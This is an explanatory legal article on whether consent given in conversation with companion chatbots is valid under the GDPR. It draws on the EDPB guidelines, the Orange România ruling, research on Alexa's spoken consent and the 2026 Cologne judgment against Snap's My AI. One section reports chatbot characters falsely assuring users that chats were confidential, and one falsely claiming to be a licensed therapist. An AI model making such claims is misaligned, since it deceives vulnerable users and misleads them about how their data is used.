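# Whether consent obtained through persuasive conversation is valid under data protection law

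## What does data protection law mean by consent?

Data protection law governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. In the European Union the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. An organisation that wants to use information about someone needs a legal ground recognised by the GDPR, the best known of which is the person's consent. Most official guidance on consent deals with forms, tick boxes and cookie banners. A chatbot can instead ask for agreement in the middle of a friendly conversation, or draw out private details without asking for agreement at all.

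Suppose a woman in the EU uses a companion chatbot, which a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant. She types that her doctor has diagnosed her with multiple sclerosis and that nobody at work knows. The chatbot says it is sorry to hear that and asks whether she would like it to remember this, so she doesn't have to explain it again. She types "yes, please". She has agreed in the everyday sense, but it is less clear whether she has consented in the legal sense, because the law sets conditions on the request as well as the answer.

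### Personal data, controllers and the six legal bases

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The message about the diagnosis is personal data if someone can link it to her, for instance through her account. "Processing" covers almost anything a company does with such data, including collecting and storing it, so the company began processing her health information when the message reached its servers, before the chatbot asked whether to remember it.

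The legal duties fall mainly on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to use the data. Here the controller is the company behind the app, not the chatbot. A company based outside the EU has the same duties if it offers its service to people in the EU, even free of charge.

The proposed Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data. The European Parliament's own negotiations have paused over divisions within its largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The existing text remains in force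 until the institutions agree.

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, processing is lawful only if at least one of six legal bases applies:

- Consent: the person has agreed to the processing for one or more specific purposes.
- Contract: the controller needs the data to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps that she requested before entering into one.
- Legal obligation: the controller needs the data to comply with a law.
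- Vital interests: the processing is necessary to protect someone's life.
- Public task: the controller needs the data for official functions or a task in the public interest.
- Legitimate interests: the controller or a third party has a legitimate need for the data, and the person's own interests and rights do not override it. The balance tips more easily towards the person if she is a child.

Five of these depend on necessity. Consent is the exception, as Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out in *The role of consent in an algorithmic society*, and it rests on the notion that people make conscious, rational and free choices. This notion took hold in the 1960s, when growing computing power led privacy scholars to argue that each person should decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Custers and colleagues also describe a growing literature in which researchers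 claim that people do not choose this way in practice, because they lack time and information and have predictable biases. This matters for consent because the person's choice has to justify processing that the controller may not strictly need, so most of the rules concern the quality of that choice.

### The four elements of the definition

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data ...". The data subject is the person the data concern, and she must show her agreement by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The most detailed official reading of this definition is *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they are a good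 indication of how regulators will approach a case. The EDPB's shorter *Consent under GDPR* (2026) treats the four elements as cumulative, so consent is invalid if any one is missing.

Consent is freely given only if the person has a real choice. Article 7(4) singles out one kind of pressure, making a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that works only for people who accept location tracking and behavioural advertising, which photo editing does not require. Unequal power can also undermine consent. Employees can rarely refuse their employer without fear of the consequences, so the EDPB advises employers against relying on consent for most purposes. It adds that similar imbalances may occur elsewhere.

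Two other examples in the EDPB guidelines apply to the request to remember. In one, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, then works only to a limited extent after a user withdraws her consent. The EDPB concludes that her consent was never valid. In the other, a fashion retailer asks to collect more data on shopping preferences to tailor its discounts. A customer who withdraws goes back to general discounts, which the EDPB does not consider harm because she loses only a permissible incentive. By this reasoning, it is fair for a user who refuses the memory feature to go without it. Consent would be in doubt if refusing locked her out of the app or made the chatbot noticeably colder. The guidelines also treat consent as invalid where any "inappropriate pressure or influence" prevents a person from exercising her free will, which leaves open how much friendly persuasion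 is too much.

For consent to be specific, it must relate to a definite purpose, and a controller with several purposes must let people accept one and refuse another. The EDPB describes a cable television network that collects viewing habits, with consent, to recommend films. If the network later wants to let other companies use the same data to target advertising, it needs new consent. "Improving users' experience" is too vague to count as a purpose. So even if the woman with multiple sclerosis validly agreed to let the chatbot bring up her diagnosis in later conversations, she did not agree to let the company train its next model on it.

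For consent to be informed, according to the EDPB, the person must know at least who the controller is, the purpose of each operation, what type of data the controller will use, and that they can withdraw. Where relevant, they must also be told about automated decisions and the risks of sending the data to countries without adequate protection. The controller must use language that an average person understands and may not hide the information in general terms and conditions. It may present the information orally or in an audio message, so a chatbot could in principle deliver it. In the example, the chatbot told the user about only one benefit, that she would not have to explain herself again. Unless she already knew which company would keep the information and what for, her consent was not informed.

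To give an unambiguous indication of consent, a person must do something. Typing or saying "yes" can be enough, but silence and pre-ticked boxes are not. A controller also cannot infer consent from someone scrolling through a page or continuing to use a service. The EDPB insists that people must be able to distinguish the act of consenting from other acts, so it does not accept agreement to a service's general terms as consent to the use of personal data. Consent must also come before the processing that depends on it.

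### Asking, withdrawing, and the stricter cases

Article 7 of the GDPR adds conditions on how a controller asks for consent and what happens afterwards. If a written declaration also deals with other matters, the request for consent must be clearly distinguishable from them. The EDPB applies the same standard to electronic requests and accepts that a request may need to interrupt the user to some extent to be effective. But under the GDPR's preamble, requests should not disrupt the service unnecessarily. Both aims are hard to meet in a chat, because the less a request interrupts the conversation, the easier it is to overlook.

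A person may withdraw consent at any time. The controller must tell her so before she agrees, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival that collects consent with one click on a website but handles withdrawals through a call centre open only on business days, which breaches Article 7. Someone who consents through an app must be able to withdraw through the same app. The controller must also be able to show that the person consented, which is difficult when the evidence is a long and intimate conversation.

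Under Article 8, when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent, the child can consent alone from the age of 16, or from a lower age set by national law, which cannot be below 13. For younger children, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check this. Article 8 does not apply if the company makes clear that its service is only for adults, but the EDPB will disregard that statement if the site's content or the marketing plans contradict it. Preventive and counselling services do not need a parent's consent, so a child can, for example, use an online chat run by a child protection service without a parent's prior permission.

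Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special category data, which include data on health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions, unless a listed exception applies. The GDPR's preamble describes health data broadly, as information on a disease or medical history from any source, so a patient's own account in a chat window is health data just as a hospital record is. To process special category data, a controller needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. The exceptions do not include performing a contract or legitimate interests. Some cover employment law, medical care by professionals bound to secrecy, and data that the person has manifestly made public, but for most companion apps the realistic option is explicit consent.

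For consent to be explicit, the person must expressly state her agreement. According to the EDPB, "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data" would be sufficient, but "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" would not. A signature is not required. A person can give explicit consent by telephone if the caller explains the choice fairly and clearly and asks for a specific confirmation. For medical data, the EDPB suggests a two-step procedure in which the person replies "I agree" to an email and then confirms through a link or a code.

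### Three situations

The story of the diagnosis contains three different situations, and the legal answer may differ for each.

The woman could have consented when she opened her account. The app will normally have shown her a sign-up notice, and the company may want her acceptance to cover every later conversation, but accepting general terms is not consent under data protection law. Ticking a separate box that named health data and a specific purpose would be more likely to count, because the EDPB accepts that asking once can be enough. Even then, she would have ticked it without knowing that she would fall ill or tell the chatbot about it.

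Another is consent given in chat, the "yes" she typed when the chatbot offered to remember. The chatbot asked and she answered, so the doubts are about how much the question told her and how the conversation led up to it.

She sent the message about her diagnosis earlier, when nobody had asked her to agree to anything. She may have volunteered it, or the chatbot may have asked why she sounded tired. If she revealed it because of what the chatbot asked or said, it is an elicited disclosure. She described her health but did not mention what the company might do with that information.

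### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and dark patterns

All three situations can involve influence, and the terms for it are easy to confuse. Persuasion leaves a person able to weigh reasons, as when a chatbot explains that if it keeps a record of her diagnosis, it could ask about her next appointment, and that she can delete the record later. Manipulation bypasses or impairs her judgement. For example, the chatbot might write that it would feel abandoned if she made it forget. Deception gives her a false belief, for instance that nobody at the company can read the chat when its staff can. A dark pattern, which EU data protection authorities call a deceptive design pattern, steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Custers and colleagues give the example of cookie settings that default to the most intrusive option, so that users have to make an effort to protect their privacy.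 The categories overlap, since a designer can build manipulation or deception into a script. The GDPR defines none of these terms. The practices affect consent through its four elements, mostly because a deceived person is not properly informed and a manipulated person may not have chosen freely.

### What follows when consent is invalid

If consent is invalid, the processing that relied on it is unlawful unless another legal basis applies. For health data, the controller would also need another Article 9 exception. The EDPB also objects to changing the legal basis later. A company that told people it relied on consent may not switch to legitimate interests when the consent proves invalid, because it had to choose and disclose its basis when it collected the data.

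Invalid consent is worse for a company than withdrawn consent. When someone withdraws consent, the company must stop the processing that relied on it, but the processing it did before then remains lawful. If the consent was never valid, the earlier processing had no legal basis either. Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have unlawfully processed data erased, subject to exceptions such as the need to defend a legal claim. People can also claim compensation under Article 82 for any damage they suffered, including non-material damage, and can complain to a data protection authority.

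The authority can also impose a fine. For breaches of the basic principles, including the conditions for consent, the maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of Article 8, on children's consent, have a lower maximum of €10 million or 2 per cent. When setting the amount, the authority must consider, among other factors, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and what categories of data it used.

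## Can a person give valid consent inside a conversation?

The GDPR's preamble accepts oral and electronic statements of consent as well as forms and tick boxes, so the format of the "yes, please" that the woman with multiple sclerosis typed is acceptable. It is harder to determine what the chatbot has to tell her and ask her for that answer to count as valid consent, even if nothing in the conversation put her under emotional pressure.

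### Spoken and typed agreement

In its guidelines on consent, the EDPB suggests that someone could agree by swiping a bar across a screen or turning a smartphone in a figure of eight, as long as the company has made clear what the movement means. It also accepts a recorded oral statement, but considers what information the person had before speaking.

In one of its examples, a hospital needs dental records for a research project. The hospital obtains explicit consent by telephoning patients who have volunteered to be on a list of possible participants and recording each of them agreeing to the use of their data for that particular project.

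During a telephone call, a person can give the specific confirmation that explicit consent needs by speaking or pressing a button. The EDPB is less confident about oral statements in general. It accepts that they can be explicit enough "in theory", but the controller may find it difficult to prove that it met all the conditions when it recorded the statement.

A typed chat leaves a transcript, so the company can easily show what the user answered, but it also has to show what she was asked. For online consent, the EDPB suggests keeping information about the session, a description of the consent procedure at the time and a copy of the information the person saw. One copy of a web form's text covers every user, but a language model may phrase the same question differently in each conversation, so the company would need to keep the wording from each one.

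### Orange România: oral consent and a box ticked by the seller

The EU's highest court has considered a company's claim of oral consent in a case about mobile phone contracts. In March 2018 the operator Orange România signed paper contracts with customers and attached copies of their identity documents. According to one clause, the customer knew about and consented to the storage of the copy. The box next to this clause was crossed on only some contracts. The Romanian data protection authority fined the company and ordered it to destroy the copies because the company had not shown that the customers had validly consented. The company challenged the decision before the Regional Court in Bucharest, which asked the EU court what makes consent specific, informed and freely given.

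Orange România argued that the customers had consented orally. It said that before anyone signed, its sales agents explained why the company wanted the copies and told customers they had a choice. According to the company, the agents ticked the box only after a customer had freely agreed.

An Advocate General may give the judges independent advice before they rule on a case. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar in Orange Romania*, Szpunar (2020) noted that the company gave contracts to customers who refused consent, despite what its general terms indicated, but completed a special form about the refusal. According to Inside Privacy's *Advocate General Delivers Opinion on GDPR Consent*, he considered the consent invalid even if staff had told customers that they could refuse by writing so by hand on the contract.

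The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Orange România SA v ANSPDCP* (2020), also found that such contracts did not demonstrate valid consent. Customers must actively consent, but the sales agents had ticked the consent box for them. The customers signed the contracts, but a signature on a whole contract does not prove that someone read and understood a particular clause. The Court also doubted whether the clause stood out clearly enough from the others, and whether the words "identification purposes" gave customers enough information.

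The Court also objected to how the company handled refusal. The contract could mislead customers into thinking they could not get a phone subscription unless they agreed. Customers who refused also had to sign the extra form, which could unduly affect their freedom to say no. Because a company must show that people actively agreed, it cannot require them to actively refuse. Any one of these faults (the pre-ticked box, the misleading terms or the extra form) is enough to prevent the contract from demonstrating consent.

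The Orange România judgment does not rule out valid oral consent. The Court decided what the contracts could prove and left the remaining facts to the Romanian court. If the company had recorded its agents' conversations, it would have had different evidence.

A chatbot company is in a better position in one respect, because the transcript contains the user's own words. But its software may turn those words into a database setting such as "share health data: yes". Like the sales agent's tick, that setting records how the company interpreted the answer, and it does not make an unclear answer any clearer. The Court also held that a company cannot infer consent to data processing from a wish that the person expressed about something else. So a user who shows that she wants comfort or understanding from the chatbot has not thereby agreed to the storage of her medical history.

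### Research on verbal consent for voice assistants

Companies asked for consent in conversation before companion chatbots became common. In 2021 Amazon introduced "voice-forward consent", a feature of its voice assistant Alexa that lets outside developers ask for personal data in the middle of a spoken exchange. In Amazon's sample dialogue, a user asks for a taxi, and the taxi service explains that it needs her name, location and mobile number to find a ride. Alexa then asks for her permission and tells her she can answer "I approve" or "no".

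Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, argued that Alexa's spoken consent procedure undermines informed consent. Alexa prompts users again after eight seconds, so they feel rushed. Because they have already spent time on the request, they may also agree only to avoid starting again with another service. The sample dialogue takes about twenty seconds to deliver but covers little more than the name of the service and the data it wants. Users could not withdraw consent by voice, and Alexa did not tell them how else to do so. Alexa and the outside service also sounded the same, so users could not tell which one was speaking.

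Seymour, Coté and Such (2023) then asked eight experts from universities, industry and public policy what a better procedure would require. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* reports their Delphi study, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see one another's ratings and comments, and can then change their minds. The 41 statements came from the GDPR, earlier work on privacy and consent, and guidance on oral consent in academic research. The experts rated each statement from 1 to 5 for how relevant it was, how easily developers could act on it and how usable the result would be. In the second round they reconsidered the statements that had divided them most, and in the third the researchers asked them individual questions.

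Seven statements received very high ratings on all three scales in the first round:

- The request should tell users how to withdraw consent.
- It should be clearly distinct from the outside service's own speech, for example in a different voice.
- The user should have to make a clear affirmative statement.
- Users should be able to revoke access with a voice command.
- The request should tell users whether the service will track them on the platform or elsewhere on the internet.
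- Platforms should require every service that uses verbal consent to publish a privacy policy.
- Platforms should regularly check that the links to those policies still work.

The experts disagreed about how much a spoken request should contain. They agreed that the purposes of the processing were relevant, but not on whether the assistant should read them out, and they were similarly divided over the controller's name and the storage period. Some warned that a speech-only process would be too long to use. The researchers concluded that the most likely arrangement is a short spoken exchange backed by a written privacy policy.

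The EDPB accepts layered notices, with the essentials first and the details behind them. But if the first layer omits the company's identity or purpose, the company will struggle to show that consent was informed, unless it can prove that the person opened the rest. One expert thought a pointer to the privacy policy would be enough in most cases where the service did not collect special category data. Companion chatbots often collect such data, so a pointer would not be enough for them.

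Seymour and colleagues drew six recommendations from these discussions. Assistants should use the language of consent only where consent is the actual legal basis, because otherwise a company might take the data even after the user says "no". They should also make clear at the start whether the service needs the data to work, and let users withdraw consent by speaking. Platforms should share responsibility for the services they host. The other two recommendations would reduce the number of decisions by letting people set general rules in advance and by giving third parties more scope to consent for them. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR makes this difficult, since nobody can give specific and informed consent to companies and purposes they do not yet know.

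These are the judgements of eight people, none of them a practising lawyer, and the researchers did not test the proposals on users. Some of the problems do not carry over to typed chat, where text stays on the screen, an app need not rush the user, and a message can contain a link. The lack of a distinct voice may be a greater problem for companion chatbots, however. With Alexa, the formal question at least came from the platform itself, but in a companion app it may come from the same character that has just been comforting the user.

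### Testing the reply "sure"

Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis has told her companion chatbot that she is exhausted and frightened of losing her job. After several sympathetic replies, the chatbot asks, "Shall I remember this and share it with partners so I can help you better?" She types "sure".

The question combines two purposes, remembering the diagnosis so the chatbot can refer to it later and sharing it with other companies. She may want only one, but her "sure" applies to both. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that asks, in a single request, for consent to send marketing emails and to share customers' details with other companies in its group. It considers that consent invalid.

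Neither purpose is specific. "Help you better" could mean medication reminders, advertisements for supplements or training the next model. "This" might refer to the diagnosis, the fear of losing her job or the whole conversation. Splitting the question in two would still leave each half vague.

Her consent is not informed either. The chatbot has not told her which company is asking, who the partners are or that she can change her mind. The EDPB says a request must name every other controller that intends to rely on the consent. It need not name companies that only process data on the controller's behalf, such as a hosting provider, although the controller must list them, or at least their categories, elsewhere. The Court in *Orange România* said people should also know the period of the processing. The EDPB's minimum list does not mention it, but a careful company would put the storage period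 in the request.

Of the requirements for valid consent, the reply comes closest to meeting unambiguity. The chatbot asked a question and she answered it, which is active behaviour. But people often type "sure" in chats, for example to accept a breathing exercise or keep a conversation going. The EDPB wants people to be able to distinguish the act of consenting from other acts, and nothing marked this "sure" as different. A regulator might accept that she agreed to something, but it would be hard to establish what she agreed to.

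Consent to the use of health data must also be explicit, and hers is not, mainly because the chatbot did not use the word "consent" or mention health data. The shortness of her answer matters less. The EDPB accepts a screen with "yes" and "no" boxes if the accompanying text clearly indicates consent, so a single word can be enough when it answers an express request.

Finally, withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it. If she consented by typing "sure" in an app, sending her to a settings page on a website would make withdrawing harder than consenting.

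### A request that would pass

To fix the form of the request, the company would have to separate the purposes and supply the missing facts. A request to remember the diagnosis could read:

> Example Ltd, which runs this app, asks for your consent to store what you wrote today about your multiple sclerosis, so that the chatbot can refer to it in later conversations. We would use it for nothing else and delete it after 12 months. If you say no, you can go on chatting as before. You can withdraw your consent at any time by typing "forget my health information". You can agree by typing "I consent".

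Sharing needs its own request, and the company should make it only if it has a definite recipient and purpose in mind:

> Example Ltd asks for your separate consent to send your name, your email address and the fact that you have multiple sclerosis to Example Clinic, so that it can invite you to its support groups. The clinic would keep these details for six months. You can refuse and still use the chatbot, including its memory. You can withdraw at any time by typing "stop sharing", and we will then ask the clinic to delete them. You can agree by typing "I consent to sharing".

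The app should make both messages look different from the chatbot's own, the written equivalent of the distinct voice the experts favoured. Because these are medical data, the company could also ask the user to confirm by pressing a button, much as in the EDPB's two-step procedure. The promises must also be true, including the one that she can go on chatting as before.

Such messages could spoil the conversation. The first is about 75 words long and would take around half a minute to read aloud, which is a real drawback in a voice app. But there is some evidence that people who like human-like chatbots do not mind clear requests. *The Impact of Consent Management in Influencing Intention to Use Anthropomorphized Chatbot* (Robin, De Silva Kanakaratne and Crolic, 2023) compared human-like and plainer chatbots with either clear or limited notice and choice. People preferred the human-like chatbot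 when the notice and choice were clear, and the plainer one when they were limited. The experiment measured willingness to use a chatbot, not whether people understood what they agreed to.

Repeated consent requests are a more serious concern. The EDPB warns that people stop reading these requests when they see too many. If a companion chatbot asked for consent after every mention of an illness, its users would soon type "I consent" without thinking. A company could instead ask once for consent to remember health information in general, provided it used the information only for the stated purpose.

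### When the chatbot gives the wrong information

The rewritten requests work only if the user receives accurate information, and a language model may misstate what its operator does with data. Researchers tested five widely used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to chat with. *No license required* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) reports that all five falsely assured the researchers that what they shared was confidential. Under Character.AI's terms of service and privacy policy, the company collects users' chats and may share data with third parties.

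The same American consumer group, the Consumer Federation of America (2025), had already complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about chatbots on both Character.AI and Meta's platforms that promised confidentiality against their providers' own policies. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes an exchange that closely resembles the "sure" example. A reporter told a chatbot on Meta's Instagram that they were severely depressed. The chatbot responded with sympathy, then claimed to be a licensed psychologist, promised that everything was "completely confidential" and asked how the reporter felt about sharing more. These tests involved a small number of therapist characters, so they do not show how often chatbots in general make such mistakes.

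A model that plays a therapist is likely to promise confidentiality because real therapists do. How confidential the conversation actually is can often be complicated, and the model cannot work it out from the conversation. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) reviewed the practices of chatbot providers and found that all of them reserve the right to have people read conversations. At one provider, when users agree to help improve the model, their chats are stored for five years instead of 30 days. At at least two others, one click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrides the user's opt-out for the whole conversation. Before its chatbot promised to use a diagnosis "for nothing else", a company would have to check every such practice.

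If the chatbot gives false information before the user agrees, her consent is probably not informed. The company might reply that its privacy policy was accurate and that she could have read it. In *Orange România*, the company instead relied on what its agents had said to make up for a misleading contract, but the Court's standard was whether the person could easily understand the consequences of consenting. If the chatbot has just told the user that her messages are confidential, she has little reason to look for a policy that contradicts it. The company also chose to let its chatbot answer questions about confidentiality. Neither the judgment nor the EDPB's guidelines deal with a controller whose own software contradicts its written notice, so the point is not settled law.

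Companies can reduce the risk by writing the request themselves and having the app display it word for word, rather than letting the model compose it. This also gives them a fixed text to keep as a record. A fixed request does not help if the user then asks "who are the partners?" and the model invents an answer. The experts in the 2023 study liked the idea of letting people ask questions before consenting, but doubted that anyone could build an assistant that answered accurately. One of them suggested offering a limited set of questions instead. A companion app could offer prepared answers about who receives the data, for what purpose and for how long, and send any other question to a member of staff.

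## Does telling a chatbot something count as consent to its use?

People often tell a chatbot something before anyone asks for their consent. The woman with multiple sclerosis typed her diagnosis before the chatbot offered to remember it. If that message counted as consent to the use of her diagnosis, the company would never have to ask for her consent. In autumn 2026 a German court and the Belgian data protection authority each ruled on what a company may do with messages like hers, and neither treated the messages themselves as consent.

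### Disclosing is not agreeing

Disclosing a fact to someone is different from consenting to their use of it for a particular purpose. For example, a customer who shows a pharmacist a rash reveals something about their health but does not agree to receive advertisements for skin cream.

The GDPR's definition of consent leads to the same result. The woman's message mentioned no purpose, so it could not be specific. She did not know whether the company would use the diagnosis to train a model or to choose advertisements, so she was not informed. Her message was unambiguous only as a statement about her health. The company also starts processing the diagnosis as soon as the message arrives, so if that message counted as consent, she would have had no chance to decide beforehand whether to allow the processing.

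A company does not need to treat a user's wish for the chatbot to read and answer her message as consent, because for ordinary messages it can say that it is performing the contract under which it offers her the chatbot. Her wish for an answer also does not cover other uses of the message. In *Orange România* the Court of Justice refused to infer consent to data processing from a wish about something else, and the European Data Protection Board does not accept continued use of a service as consent.

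When a user tells a chatbot her diagnosis, she is not agreeing to its use, whether she volunteered it or the chatbot drew it out of her. How the chatbot got her to talk could still matter under Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to process data fairly.

### Why operators rely on contract and legitimate interests

For ordinary messages, consent is often the least convenient legal basis for a company. Contract and legitimate interests cover every user from the start, while consent covers only the users who agree. They can also withdraw it later, which is awkward once their messages have helped to train a model.

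Contract is a narrow legal basis for processing data. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21, July 2023), the Court of Justice held that processing is necessary for a contract only if the company could not achieve the contract's main purpose without it. The case arose after Germany's competition authority forbade Facebook's owner, Meta, to combine people's Facebook activity with their activity on other websites and apps without their consent. Under the Court's test, a chatbot operator can read a message and reply to it, and can probably keep earlier messages so that the conversation makes sense. It cannot use the contract to justify advertising, because the chatbot could answer just as well without it.

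Legitimate interests can cover more, but the company's interest has to outweigh those of the people concerned, which depends partly on what they can reasonably expect. In the Meta case the Court said that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to personalise advertising with their data without their consent, so Meta's interest did not outweigh theirs.

On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis for training AI models on data from social networks, according to Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks*. The court took into account that the data came only from adults' accounts, that users had published it voluntarily and that the company had taken steps to de-identify it. That reasoning does not easily apply to private chats with a companion chatbot, because the user has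 not published them.

When a company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, a user who dislikes the processing has to object to it under Article 21 of the GDPR, which she can do only if she knows about it. Whether the company can rely on this basis therefore depends heavily on what it tells its users, and several of the cases below were decided on that point.

Neither basis is enough on its own for special category data. As soon as a user types a diagnosis into a chat, a company relying on either basis needs something more, usually explicit consent.

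The Meta judgment made Article 9's prohibition harder to avoid. The case partly concerned visits to websites and apps that can reveal something sensitive, such as a dating site. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data reveal such information, whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. It also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

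The exception for data that people have manifestly made public does not cover private chatbot messages either. The Court applies it only where someone has knowingly chosen to make the information available to the general public, and these messages reach only the company and perhaps its suppliers.

### The Snap case

The Regional Court in Cologne (Landgericht Köln), which ranks below the Higher Regional Court, applied the Meta judgment on 17 September 2026 to My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat that builds on ChatGPT. Snapchat is an app for sending photos, short videos and messages, open to users from the age of 13.

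According to the Landgericht Köln's judgment in *33 O 120/24* (2026), users had to accept Snapchat's privacy policy and terms when they registered. Before their first chat with My AI, the app showed them a further notice, once, which they had to confirm by pressing "Okay". The notice stated that the app would keep everything in the chat unless they deleted it, and that My AI could use the information they gave it to improve the products of the parent company, Snap Inc., and to personalise their experience, "including ads". The rest of the notice warned that answers might be false or harmful and that users should not rely on the chatbot's advice.

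The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued Snap Group Limited, the London subsidiary that contracts with German users. *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the federation sent a warning letter in October 2023 and filed its claim in March 2024. The federation argued that Snap needed explicit consent because users, and minors in particular, were telling My AI sensitive things, and that Snap had not obtained it. It also argued that none of the six legal bases in Article 6 applied.

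Snap responded that its London company collected no data itself and that only the American parent did. It relied on legitimate interests, and said that it processed no sensitive data and that the advertising in My AI depended on the context of the chat, not on a profile of the user. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, Snap also pointed out that it advised users not to share sensitive information. It argued that users who did so anyway were forcing the data on Snap, and that Article 9 did not apply to such an "imposed collection".

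The court upheld the whole claim. It found that the London company was at least jointly responsible with its parent, because its terms gave it extensive rights over users' content and reserved the right to personalise advertising. It then examined whether Snap was processing sensitive data.

#### The greeting and the unread warning

Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, quotes the court's finding that users could send sensitive data to My AI and that Snap even encouraged them to do so. The judges pointed to the chatbot's greeting on first use, which told users they could ask it "all kinds of questions". They thought this encouraged people to give the chatbot personal information.

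Snap's advice against sharing sensitive information appeared on a product-specific privacy page in its "Privacy and Safety Hub". The court gave this advice little weight because it was only a non-binding recommendation and because the court assumed that most users would never see the page. The court also thought teenagers were even more likely to share sensitive information because they are less aware of the risks than adults.

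Snap's own pleadings helped to establish that it used this information for advertising. It had told the court that it looked at what users typed to decide whether to show an advertisement in My AI, and which one. It made no difference whether Snap based the advertisement on a lasting profile or only on the current chat, because it was processing the text either way.

#### The argument about forced data

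The court also rejected the idea that users had forced the data on Snap. De lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), a post on a German data protection blog, reports the court's view that neither the wording of Article 9 nor the case law of the Court of Justice requires the company to intend to process sensitive data. The court cited the Meta judgment and added that, by complaining about users forcing sensitive data on it, Snap had indirectly admitted to processing them.

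Because Article 9 applied, the court held that Snap could not rely on the general legal bases in Article 6, even where it collected sensitive and ordinary data together. Snap had not obtained explicit consent and did not claim to have. No other exception applied.

#### Why "Okay" was not consent

That was enough to decide the case, but the court also considered whether Snap's processing would have been lawful if Article 9 had not applied. It held that pressing "Okay" on the notice was not consent.

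The notice told users what My AI could do with their information but did not ask whether they agreed. Its only button was "Okay", so users could not refuse the advertising and still use the chatbot. The notice mentioned advertising in a subordinate phrase, between product improvement and a warning about wrong answers, so it did not stand out and users could not make a separate choice about it. Pressing "Okay" therefore showed only that a user had dismissed the notice, and perhaps read it.

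Snap could not rely on legitimate interests either. The court followed a January 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice (case C-394/23), under which a company relying on legitimate interests has to tell people what those interests are when it collects their data. Snap had told its users neither its interests nor its legal basis. The court therefore did not need to weigh Snap's interests against those of its users, but it doubted that Snap would have won, because the service was also aimed at minors.

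#### What the order covers

The court prohibited Snap from using personal data collected through My AI for advertising without a legal basis, in the way the notice described. It also banned pre-ticked consent boxes in Snapchat's advertising settings and the pre-selection of alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. Each breach can cost Snap up to €250,000.

The court tied each prohibition to a screenshot, so the order does not directly bind other companies or prevent Snap from asking for consent in a different way. The order also covers only advertising. The judges did not rule on whether Snap may answer a user who mentions an illness or train a model on the conversation.

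The judgment is not final. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026), Snap told *Der Spiegel* that it plans to challenge the ruling. An appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court, which in 2025 accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training, though that training used public posts. Meanwhile, the federation can enforce the order if it provides security of €20,000.

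On 1 October, two weeks after the judgment, another German regulator, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, publicly warned about the data protection risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026).

### The trouble with free-text fields

Lawyers who advise companies have objected more to the court's reasoning than to its result. Companies can receive sensitive information they did not ask for. De lege data gives the example of job applicants who mention a disability or an illness in a covering letter, or whose CV shows that they volunteer for a church. Customers also describe their health in contact forms and emails. No company can prevent this entirely, so if unwanted information is enough to trigger Article 9, the problem reaches well beyond chatbots. Pfitzer thinks the reasoning also applies to customer service bots, shopping assistants and software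 that books appointments.

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot, "I have MS and can't manage the stairs, can you deliver to my flat?" She and the shop both want the delivery arranged. But the shop is now processing health data, so on a strict view it would need her explicit consent just to pass the message to the driver, a requirement that would protect her very little.

In Löffel Abrar's *Art. 9 DSGVO und KI-Chatbots*, the lawyer Sebastian Laoutoumai argues that the Cologne court may have read too much into the Meta judgment. He thinks the Court of Justice decided when data count as sensitive, but not necessarily when a company has collected them. The message alone is enough to determine whether it reveals an illness, but whether the company collected that information might also depend on what the company intended or did. On this view, which he acknowledges is disputed, a company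 becomes responsible for unwanted data only when it deliberately uses them.

He finds some support in a report by the data protection authority of the German state of Saarland, which considered that a company does not "collect" data that reach it unrequested if it does not intend to process them. But the authority was discussing the duty to inform people under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, so its statement is at best indirect support on Article 9. The report also predates the Meta judgment by several years.

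Laoutoumai's distinction is reasonable for the furniture shop, at least if the shop deletes the remark about MS after the delivery. It would not have helped Snap, which received sensitive messages and also used what people typed to choose advertisements. That is deliberate further use on any reading. The operator of a companion chatbot that asks users how they are feeling would be in an even weaker position, because it could not claim that the answers were unsolicited.

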